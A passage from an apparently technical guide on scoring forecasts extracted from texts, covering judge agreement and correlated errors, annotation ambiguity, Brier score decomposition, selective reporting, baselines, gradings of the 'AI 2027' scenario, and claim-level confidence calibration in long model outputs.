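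To estimate q₀ and q₁, a project needs a sample of events with trustworthy verdicts, including enough of each kind of verdict. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then adding more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most. Their confidence interval accounts for the size of this sample and the number of events scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable if the judge is little better than chance. If q₀ and q₁ are both 0.55, a one-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the corrected share.

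### When judges make the same mistakes

Independence is probably the weakest of these assumptions. If the judges' errors have a correlation of r, their rate of agreement is

A = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

An agreement rate of 79% implies that each judge is 88% accurate if their errors are uncorrelated, but only 70% accurate if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. If judges mark 70% of events as true, the corrected share is 76% in the first case and 100% in the second. The original formula would rate two copies of a model as perfectly accurate if they always gave the same answer.

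People make the same mistakes when they rely on the same source. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims from model answers, and both agreed with the original verdict on 94% of them, but they received the same passages as the original annotators. The high agreement shows that people read the passages in the same way, but not that the passages were the right evidence. To test a verdict on Norland's power prices, the second judge should search for the data independently.

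Models can share mistakes even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

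The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Some of the correlation between their errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers, which would make every accurate judge seem wrong on the same items. Even so, two versions of a small Qwen model that differed only in training seed surprisingly had less correlated errors (0.36 to 0.39) than the three models did.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, but they were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. The models were scored against the majority view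 of 100 people, and some sentences were chosen because those people disagreed about them, so some of the models' errors may have been defensible readings.

Neither experiment asked models whether events had happened, so the correlations may differ for that task. Adding weaker models isn't an obvious solution either. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six frontier ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok.

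A project that uses model judges should measure their accuracy against human verdicts instead of inferring it from how often they agree. When the models disagree, the person checking them should be able to reject both answers. In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a human settled their disagreements. The human sided with GPT in about 49% of the disagreements and with Claude in about 41%, and judged both wrong in the remaining tenth.

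### Telling error from ambiguity

The corrections above assume that each prediction has one right answer. Some wording permits two, so judges can disagree without either being mistaken. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) separate three causes of disagreement: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and having to choose one label when several seem reasonable.

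Requiring annotators to choose a single label can create disagreement between people who interpret a text the same way. Suppose two annotators both think that "will claim the credit" could be either a prediction or rhetoric. If each has to choose one and picks at random, they will disagree half the time. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting annotators mark every label they consider reasonable, which would show that these two agree.

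One way to test whether annotators disagree because a sentence is ambiguous is to write out each possible meaning and ask again. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, using sentences that experts had identified as ambiguous. In one, set in March, a couple planned to schedule their wedding for "next December". Nine annotators judged whether this meant the wedding was planned for the following year. Three thought it did, four thought it didn't, and two thought the sentence left it open. When the sentence was reworded to say "December next year" or "the coming December", all nine agreed on the answer for each version.

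Kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after this kind of rewriting. The initial agreement was unusually low because the experiment used only ambiguous sentences. People accepted 97% of the genuine readings, but also 47% of the distractors, which were loose paraphrases made by machine translation. A coder should therefore keep a second reading only if it could change the verdict and readers find it natural in context.

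Prediction E might mean that a minister says government policy lowered prices, or that the government makes this claim a theme of its election campaign. If judges agree once they know which reading to use, the original wording was ambiguous. If they still disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake or missed some evidence. Asking the same judge again a few weeks later can reveal lapses of attention.

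Collecting more labels can also help distinguish annotator errors from real ambiguity. Occasional errors should leave a clear majority, while real ambiguity may keep annotators divided however many take part. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier work that found such persistent disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another.

Some claims are too vague for any verdict. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing who the senator is. Eight experts and a model examined claims from 29 fact-checking datasets. In most datasets, more than a quarter of claims were impossible to check even with a web search. The model usually judged claims to be somewhat more checkable than the experts did, so a model judge may give verdicts on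 predictions that a person would call undecidable.

### Majority vote, adjudication and keeping every label

Majority vote works well when disagreement comes from occasional independent errors, but it tends to discard predictions that are only implied. If a report hints at ten events and two out of five annotators notice each hint, a majority vote would exclude all ten.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes a similar problem with enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label these "none". A classifier trained on the majority labels found 61% of the implicit cases, while one trained on the full spread of labels found 71%. The two classifiers also had different training objectives, so the spread of labels may not explain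 the whole improvement.

In adjudication, another person or a discussion settles each disagreement. This suits cases where one annotator found evidence that the other missed, but on ambiguous text it can replace a real division of opinion with one person's preference. Metropolitansky and Larson settled disagreements in two of their three groups of answers by using the label from the annotator who was also an author of the paper. The same author decided the disputed cases in the third group. An adjudicator who took no part in the annotation is safer, and *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) used one for the 16.6% of its claims that needed adjudication. For model-written reports, the adjudicator also shouldn't know which model wrote the text.

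Keeping every label avoids deciding too early whether a disputed statement is a prediction, but the score then has to be calculated carefully. If three out of five coders consider E a prediction, it can count with a weight of 0.6. In the earlier example, where only A fails, the Brier score is then 0.213, compared with 0.201 if E counts fully and 0.236 if it is excluded.

When judges disagree about an outcome, averaging the scores is better than averaging the verdicts. Suppose a prediction has a probability of 0.75, and one judge says it came true while the other says it failed. The squared-error penalties are 0.0625 and 0.5625, which average 0.3125. Treating the outcome as 0.5 would give a penalty of only 0.0625, the same as if both judges had said the prediction came true.

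The same choice arises with probabilities. For any outcome,

average of the readers' scores = score of their average reading + variance of the readings

The three readings of the intelligence estimate's statement about Turkey were 0.70, 0.30 and 0.50. Scoring their average gives a penalty of 0.25, while scoring each reading separately and averaging the penalties gives 0.277. If readers differ because of small errors, it makes sense to average their probabilities before scoring. If they understood the sentence differently, the average may be a forecast that none of them found in the text, so it is better to average the penalties.

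### Rerunning the score under each reading

A single agreement figure doesn't show how much the disagreement matters to the final result. The simplest way to find out is to calculate the score again with each annotator's answers. Suppose three readers give the Norland predictions these probabilities, which have the same averages as the ones used earlier:

| Prediction | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
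|---|---|---|---|
| A: battery opens in spring | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: evening prices begin to fall first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C: election takes place in June | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| D: government loses its majority | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| E: government claims the credit | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A fails, while B, C and D come true. The judges disagree about E, and one coder thinks it shouldn't be on the list at all. There are nine possible Brier scores:

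| | E came true | E failed | E is not a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.193 | 0.353 | 0.238 |
| Reader 2 | 0.201 | 0.301 | 0.236 |
| Reader 3 | 0.228 | 0.268 | 0.245 |

The scores range from 0.193 to 0.353. Most of that spread comes from not knowing whether E came true, so another search for evidence about E would be more useful than a fourth reader. No reader in the table is consistently the most favourable to the author, since Reader 1 gives the best score if E came true and the worst if it failed.

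A full report has too many combinations of answers to list, so coders can substitute one reader's answers at a time and keep the agreed answers for everything else. They should use the same reader for the whole report, because choosing a reader at random for each prediction would let habits like the ten-point difference above cancel out. Each way of splitting the text needs a separate rerun, with new probabilities for any claims that change.

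Often only a sample of the claims will have more than one annotator. *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026) records how often senior reviewers changed each type of label given by junior fact-checkers, then uses those rates to adjust the labels on posts that only a junior had checked. A forecasting project could randomly change its single-annotator verdicts at similar rates, recalculate the score many times and report the spread.

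When comparing two models, disagreement between annotators matters mainly if it changes the difference between the models' scores. Disagreement over a small share of labels can change that difference noticeably. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), two model raters disagreed on only 57 of 1,200 labels. The paper compares three differences between conditions. Changing the rater left one at 2.3 points and moved the others from 7.0 to 10.7 and from −16.7 to −19.0, but all three kept their direction. If changing the annotator reverses which of two forecasting models scores better, coders should report that the ranking is unresolved, even if the average score favours one of them.

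## Computing scores and comparing texts fairly

Once every prediction has an inferred probability and an outcome, computing a score takes seconds. Interpreting it is harder, because the score depends both on how accurately the author forecast events and on which events the author chose to write about.

### Building a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows how often events happened at each level of probability. The coder sorts the predictions into bands by inferred probability, finds the share of events in each band that happened, and plots that share against the band's average probability. A well-calibrated author's points lie close to the diagonal. Points below it mean events happened less often than the text suggested.

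*A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, by Stastny and Lehner, contains the data for two such curves. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports by US intelligence analysts and turned them into questions. Other experienced analysts read the reports and inferred a probability for each question. Staff from several intelligence agencies also traded on the same questions in an internal prediction market, using points instead of money.

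| Probability | Reports: events | Reports: share that happened | Market: events | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

Neither curve is close to the diagonal. Of the events that the reports seemed to put at 60% to 80%, only a third happened, and the market did no better in that band. The top band has so few events that its figures are weak evidence. Narrower bands would have left even fewer events in each, while wider ones would have hidden the difference between, say, 45% and 75%.

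### Splitting the Brier score

The same bands are enough to calculate the three parts of the Brier score:

calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (pₖ − oₖ)²

discrimination = (1/N) × Σ nₖ (oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in band k, pₖ is their average probability, oₖ is the share of them that came true, and o is the share of all N predictions that came true. As before, the Brier score is calibration error minus discrimination plus uncertainty. This is exact only if all the predictions in a band have the same probability, so it is usually an approximation.

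Using the middle of each band as its probability gives these figures for the 99 questions:

| | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.22 |
| Market | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.149 | 0.14 |

The uncertainty is the same in both rows because they cover the same events. The market did better on the other two parts. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering "no" every time would have scored 0.18 and beaten the reports. Answering 18% every time would have scored 0.15, almost as good as the market's score, but nobody could have known the 18% rate in advance.

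Some calibration error is due to chance. If an author is perfectly calibrated and the events are independent, the expected calibration error is about

(1/N) × Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

With these five bands the sum is 0.85, so chance explains only about 0.009 of the reports' 0.097. For a single report with 50 predictions, though, the expected error from chance is 0.017, nearly as large as the 0.018 that Lehner and colleagues measured across their 14 documents. One report is therefore rarely enough to show that an author is miscalibrated.

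Splitting the score into parts can also show that a better score doesn't reflect better forecasting. Li and colleagues did this for a Claude Opus model on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. The Brier score improved from 0.207 on the earlier questions to 0.193 on the later ones, but uncertainty fell by 0.018, more than the whole improvement, because the later questions had more lopsided outcomes. The model did slightly worse on the two parts that depend on the forecaster combined, because its discrimination fell by more than its calibration error did.

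### Selective reporting

An author's choice of events can have a larger effect on the score than the author's skill.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns probabilities to 100 events: 0.05 to 45 of them, 0.95 to another 45, and 0.75 to the last 10. The expected Brier score over all 100 is about 0.06, which is excellent. The forecaster then writes a report about only the last 10, because the others seem too obvious to mention. Although the forecaster is just as skilled as before, the report's expected Brier score is 0.19, its expected absolute error is 0.375, and it has no discrimination because every prediction has the same probability.

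Lehner and colleagues believe that the writers of their documents had limited space, so they left out nearly certain events and described what would happen more often than what wouldn't. They believe this is why 61% of the forecasts had inferred probabilities between 0.7 and 0.9. They conclude that error scores and discrimination are largely uninformative for such documents, but that calibration is still meaningful, because they could think of no reason why these habits would artificially produce good calibration.

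Their argument holds if the author chooses which events to write about based only on their probability. If 75% of the events an author puts at 0.75 happen, about 75% of a random sample of them will happen. The argument fails if, among events given the same probability, the author is more likely to write about those that happen than those that don't, or the reverse.

An author who likes dramatic stories could easily make that kind of selection. Suppose an author gives a probability of 0.7 to each of 50 changes, such as a government falling, and each of 50 continuations, such as a government surviving. Half of the changes and 90% of the continuations happen, so 70% of all the events happen and the author is well calibrated overall. If a report covers only the changes, the author will look badly overconfident.

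The opposite can happen when one word covers several degrees of confidence. If an author writes "likely" for events they privately give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, and readers take the word to mean 0.75, the author will look calibrated when writing about equal numbers of each. Leaving out the 0.6 events would make the author look underconfident.

Easy predictions can also lower the calibration error. If 50 predictions have a probability of 0.9 and only 70% come true, the calibration error is 0.04. Adding 50 safe predictions that readers put at 0.99, all of which come true, roughly halves the error without improving the overconfident predictions.

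The study of 99 questions is some evidence that the choice of events affects calibration. It used much the same method as Lehner and colleagues, with similar readers, but the calibration error was five times as large. Stastny and Lehner found no obvious explanation, but suspected that the questions were unusually hard. The market's poor calibration on the same questions supports this but doesn't prove it, since traders and report authors may share a bias towards expecting dramatic events. Because the researchers chose which forecasts to score, the study doesn't show that report authors themselves select events in ways that affect calibration.

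One possible cause, though probably not the main one, is that the researchers narrowed vague forecasts. In an invented example modelled on the real ones, a warning of widespread violence became a question about whether fighting would kill at least 100 people within a week. A narrower event is less likely to happen. But 28 of the 99 questions kept the vague wording, and the reports' mean absolute error was about the same on those (0.427) as on the precise ones (0.412).

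Selective reporting can therefore distort calibration, though less than it distorts the Brier score. Coders should draw separate calibration curves for changes and continuations when there are enough predictions.

### Baselines for difficulty

One way to adjust for an author's choice of events is to compare the author's score with a simple forecaster's score on the same events. Li and colleagues use the base rate as their baseline, which works for a large set of questions but not for a short report. In the example above, where every prediction is at 0.75, the author and the baseline have almost identical expected scores, and the baseline has an advantage because it is calculated from the outcomes.

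It is better to give each event its own baseline probability. A fixed reference model can forecast every extracted prediction using only what anyone could have known on the day the author wrote the text, and without seeing the text. The author's result is then

skill = baseline's Brier score − author's Brier score

Suppose one report has a Brier score of 0.19 on events where the baseline scores 0.25, and another has a score of 0.08 on events where the baseline scores 0.07. The second report's score is much lower, but only the first report improved on the baseline.

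A single correction for each topic would be less reliable. Li and colleagues found that, on questions after the training cutoff, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport. The largest difference between any two Claude models on the same questions was only 0.009, so the topic mattered far more than the choice of Claude model. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same geopolitical questions, its worst result in any category, so Opus 4.1's score doesn't show that geopolitics is easy. There were only 34 geopolitical questions, too few to measure how hard the topic is.

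An author can still score well against a baseline by choosing events that the reference model is known to predict badly. Using two or three different baselines makes this harder.

### Penalising texts that leave things out

A baseline doesn't penalise an author for making very few predictions. Fact-checking has the same problem. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, asked models to explain decisions in Formula 1 races, for which timing data supply a complete list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3's statements were the most accurate (89% supported) but covered only 46% of the facts, and the model ranked last of six when the score included coverage. In English, it covered 84% and ranked first. When five models were asked to state every fact they could, their average coverage fell from 60% to 47%.

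Open-ended text has no complete list of facts, so the fact-checking method SAFE uses a target number instead. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the formula. If a text contains T claims and S of them are supported, then

precision = S / T

recall at K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the number of facts a user wants. Suppose a cautious report makes 10 predictions, of which 9 come true, and a fuller report makes 50, of which 35 come true:

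| | Precision | F1@10 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious report | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Fuller report | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The cautious report scores higher if K is 10 but much lower if K is 40. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects the measure for this reason, calling K "a semi-arbitrary constant", and reports the number of supported claims instead. Amatya and colleagues kept the measure but found that the choice of K affected their results more than any of the five training methods they compared.

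F1@K also rewards padding. When a training method rewarded a model for supported claims, 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that were irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points across the methods that gave long answers. A list of predictions would be even easier to pad with trivial ones.

F1@K also ignores the probabilities attached to forecasts, so an author who wants a high F1@K has no reason to express doubt accurately. After coders have removed trivial predictions, it is useful as a rough check on how much an author commits to, and it should appear beside the Brier score instead of replacing it.

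### Putting the same questions to every text

The best protection against selective reporting is to prevent a text's author from choosing which events are scored. Coders write one list of questions, and readers infer each text's answer to every question. Lehner and colleagues suggested this for comparing documents because it makes error scores and discrimination meaningful again.

Readers should leave a question blank when a text doesn't address it. The coder can then fill in the baseline probability, so that those questions get exactly the baseline's score. Suppose there are 40 questions and the baseline scores 0.20 overall. Report A addresses all of them and scores 0.16. Report B addresses only the 10 easiest, where it scores 0.10 and the baseline scores 0.12. B looks better than A if each report is scored only on the questions it addresses. With the blanks filled in, B scores 0.195, which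 is clearly worse than A's 0.16.

The questions shouldn't favour any of the texts. If they all come from one report, only that report will address all of them. Coders can take an equal number of questions from each text, or write the questions before any model has written its report.

A shared list of questions also makes it easier to detect small differences between models, because two models tend to do badly on the same surprising events. On questions after the cutoff, the squared errors of different Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. With this correlation, if two models' squared errors are equally variable, testing them on the same questions instead of separate ones halves the standard error of the difference between their scores. Getting the same reduction with separate questions would take four times as many questions.

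### The comparison with a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner's study used this design. The readers' inferred probabilities had a mean absolute error of 0.416, compared with 0.302 for the market's prices on the same days. The difference was highly significant.

The market had newer information than the reports, since the questions opened 13 to 237 days after the reports came out. To allow for this, readers also estimated what each report implied given later events, but the error fell only to 0.394. The market's advantage was also smallest for the oldest reports, where we would expect it to be largest if it came from newer information.

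Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and doubted that the study had measured the reports at all. Before opening each report, the readers had given their own forecasts. Mandel calculated these Brier scores, counting each reader's forecast separately:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the reports | 0.252 |
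| Readers' own, after reading | 0.150 |

Without any help from a crowd, the readers did about as well as the market. Their own forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred from the reports, which Mandel took as a sign that they were partly reading their own opinions into the text.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) reply that some correlation between a reader's inferred probabilities and the reader's own opinions is unavoidable. Somebody who predicts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies down a website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because both have warm summers. A fairer test also compares the inferred probabilities with other readers' opinions. The correlation averaged 0.43 with the reader's own opinions and 0.26 with other readers' opinions. On this basis, they attribute about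 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities to readers' own views.

The reply is convincing on the correlation, but the readings were very noisy. Of the 83 questions with at least two readers, 22 had inferred probabilities that differed by 0.5 or more. Noise like this raises the reports' error but not the market's, because the market's prices were already numbers. The 0.114 is therefore a fair measure of how much worse the reports served these readers, which is what Lehner and Stastny say they wanted to measure. But it probably overestimates how much worse the analysts were at forecasting.

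Comparing two model-written reports avoids most of this problem. If the same people read both reports, their habits and errors affect both scores.

### Predictions from one document are not independent

Mandel's significance tests treated 258 forecasts as independent, although the forecasts concerned only 99 questions from 41 reports. A score for model-written reports has the same weakness, because a dozen predictions in one report may fail together if, for example, Norland unexpectedly goes to war.

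The intraclass correlation measures how similar the errors within a document are. The effective number of independent predictions is

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where N is the total number of predictions, m is the number per document and r is the intraclass correlation. This is the formula that gave the effective number of judges in the previous section, applied to each document. For 200 predictions from 10 documents, with r = 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 predictions are worth about 42 independent ones.

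If the squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, a 95% interval that ignores this would be the Brier score plus or minus 0.035, but the correct margin is about 0.076. With the wider interval, many apparent differences between models would no longer be statistically significant.

Extracting more predictions from the same reports adds little information. If predictions within a document have a correlation of r = 0.2, ten documents can never provide more information than 50 independent predictions, however finely a coder splits the text. Taking 5 predictions from each of 40 documents gives 200 predictions, which provide about as much information as 111 independent ones.

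Scores can differ greatly between real documents. In Lehner and colleagues' study, Stratfor's 2011 forecast for Sudan had a mean absolute error of 0.099, while its forecast for Iran and Iraq that year had one of 0.625. The unweighted average over the 14 documents is 0.37. If we treat the documents as the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.45, which is wide for a study with 187 resolved events.

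The simplest way to allow for dependence is to resample whole documents:

1. From the 10 documents, draw 10 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every prediction in each document drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two models that wrote about the same subjects, the coder should resample subjects and keep both models' reports on each. If all ten reports are about Norland's election, resampling documents isn't enough, because one result will settle much of what every report predicts. The interval will also tend to be too narrow with as few as ten documents. Collecting reports on more subjects solves both problems.

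### Two gradings of "AI 2027"

The choice of scoring rule can matter as much as the statistics. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how AI might progress to superhuman ability by the end of 2027. People wrote this scenario, but a model might produce similar text, and its stated goal was predictive accuracy.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. Its overall estimate was about 65% of the predicted pace, and it judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

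The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within categories first gives 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Treating all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, and averaging by category was meant to keep one subject from dominating. Both approaches are reasonable.

An independent tracker took a different approach in 2026 and sorted 53 predictions from the scenario by status. It listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate depends on which of these count:

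| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Only confirmed predictions succeed; all 53 count | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead and on track succeed; all 53 count | 51% |
| The same, without the 9 not yet testable | 61% |
| The same, also without the 13 emerging | 87% |

The tracker's 51% and the authors' 65% measure different things. If everything in a scenario happens at 65% of the predicted pace, an event due after 12 months takes about 18, and a strict true-or-false rule would mark every dated prediction as a failure. For example, the scenario predicted that a leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it by October. A strict rule would record only a failure, while the authors compared the pace of growth and judged actual growth to be well behind the scenario's.

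Neither grading can show whether the authors were overconfident, because neither uses probabilities. The authors later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore expected that events would probably happen later than in the scenario. Scoring each date as a forecast with probability 0.85 would penalise them for confidence they didn't have.

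The result also changed as the list of predictions changed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. It left out some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of which had been well behind, so some of the rise from 65% may come from the change of list. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used only one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

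Before the first deadline passes, anyone scoring a model's scenario should decide which predictions to include, how to weight them and how to treat any that remain unsettled. If someone later proposes a better rule, they can report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

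## How well confidence tracks accuracy in long model outputs

Some statements in a model's report are more reliable than others, and the model may have information about which ones. Possible signals are the probabilities it assigns to its own words, how often it repeats a claim when it generates the text again, and the numerical confidence it states when asked. Several studies have compared these signals with the accuracy of individual claims. Nearly all of them used statements that people could check immediately, so the results apply directly to factual commitments and only by extension to predictions.

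### Ranking and calibration

These studies usually measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means incorrect claims tend to have higher confidence than correct ones.

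In the earlier Norland example, only prediction A failed, although readers had given it a probability of 0.90. Of the four predictions that came true, only C had a higher probability, so the AUROC is 0.25. Yet the average probability was 0.82, close to the 80% of predictions that came true, which looks like excellent calibration. The example shows how probabilities can look well calibrated on average but rank predictions poorly, though one failure is far too few to measure either calibration or ranking.

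AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving every one would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. The earlier forecaster who gave every event 30% was perfectly calibrated but would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Like the calibration error in the previous section, it compares confidence with the share correct in each band, but it averages the size of the gaps instead of their squares. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, warn that both ECE and the Brier score can make a model look better than it is if its confidence in every claim roughly equals its average accuracy, so they put more weight on AUROC.

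### SALT: tasks with one right answer

Most studies of long outputs rely on a model to decide which claims are correct, and its mistakes distort the results. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) avoids this with SALT, a benchmark whose tasks each have exactly one right answer that a program can compute. The main results cover six tasks: two kinds of matrix product, predicting the output of Python code, logical deduction, replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its complementary base, and listing all the words of one category in a passage. The paper tests more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

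The benchmark scores each answer by atom, such as one matrix entry or DNA letter, and by line, such as a matrix row. A unit counts as correct only if it matches the right answer exactly. Confidence was measured mainly from the probabilities of the tokens in each unit. These probabilities were better calibrated than the confidence scores the models generated as text, and better at ranking correct units above incorrect ones.

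When Amit and colleagues pooled units from all the answers, confidence separated correct from incorrect much better for lines than for atoms. When they compared atoms only with others in the same answer, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7. This second test is closer to what a reader of one report needs. A model can get good pooled scores just by being more confident on easy tasks than on hard ones, which doesn't help the reader find the weak sentences in that report.

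Calibration differed less between lines and atoms, but that may be due as much to how the researchers converted the scores as to the models. They turned the raw scores into probabilities and reported whichever conversion worked best for each measure. The conversion that gave the lowest ECE replaced each score with the accuracy of its band. It also made the ranking worse, probably because all the items in a band then had the same score.

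Reasoning improved calibration but made confidence worse at distinguishing correct claims from incorrect ones. Across pairs of otherwise identical models, reasoning improved accuracy by 78.2% and ECE by 60.8% in relative terms, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. Higher accuracy statistically explained the whole improvement in calibration. This could happen if the models were confident throughout. For example, a model that assigns 0.95 to every claim has an ECE of 0.35 when 60% of its claims are right and 0.05 when 90% are.

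Errors also tended to follow other errors. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, later ones were right only about half the time. Part of this could be an artefact, because the program compares answers position by position, so one missing letter can cause it to mark everything afterwards as wrong. But in a separate experiment on the DNA task, the researchers altered earlier letters and had the model write a later one again. Adding mistakes made that letter less likely to be right, even though its correct value didn't depend on the altered letters. If the same happens in reports, an early mistake about Norland's power market could make later predictions less accurate, even when they have no logical connection with it.

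### Confidence from repeated answers

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary prose in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, each model wrote one main answer and ten further answers.

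The simplest method splits the main answer into claims and uses a small language model to estimate how strongly each of the other answers supports each claim:

confidence in claim s = (1/m) × Σ P(answer j entails s)

Here m is the number of other answers. A second method builds a network linking each claim to the answers that support it and scores how central each claim is. A third turns each claim into a question, samples several replies to it from the model and checks whether they agree. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence.

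The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models. For methods with several versions, the table uses the best version for each model.

| Source of confidence | Unit | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from other answers | Claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Position in the network | Claim | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Agreement between replies to a question | Claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
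| Number the model states | Claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Support from other answers | Sentence | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Confidence ranked claims better than it ranked sentences, the reverse of SALT's result, in which the larger unit did better. The answers contained about five claims per sentence, and a sentence that mixes true claims with a false one is hard to place on a single scale. A matrix entry, by contrast, is only a few tokens long and offers little to measure. The two studies also took confidence from different sources, so neither shows that small or large units are better in general. Norland's predictions A to E are much more like the claims in this study than like matrix entries.

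The question method failed because its questions can have several correct answers, so inconsistent replies don't necessarily indicate a mistake. For example, it turns "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", to which "comedian" and "writer" are also correct answers. Forecasts can have the same problem, since several people could be correct answers to "Who will claim the credit for lower power prices?"

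A manual check suggests that errors in splitting answers into claims explain little of these results. Two authors read 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misrepresented the text, 13 that needed more context and three omissions. They checked only whether the claims matched the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the claims were true by comparing them with Wikipedia. GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 89% to 92% of claims in balanced samples, though two models can share the same mistakes.

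The scores were more useful for finding doubtful claims than as probabilities. On GPT-4o's biographies, scoring each claim by its support from other answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 but a Brier score of 0.19. About 79% of those claims were correct, so assigning every claim a probability of 0.79 would have given a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of about 0.165.

Even a poorly calibrated confidence score can help make a text more accurate. Removing the less confident half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised their accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text also sounds more confident and no longer shows readers what was doubtful. Filtering a forecast report this way would be automated selective reporting. The method also takes a fair amount of computation, although generating five extra answers worked almost as well as generating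 ten.

### Training a model to state its confidence

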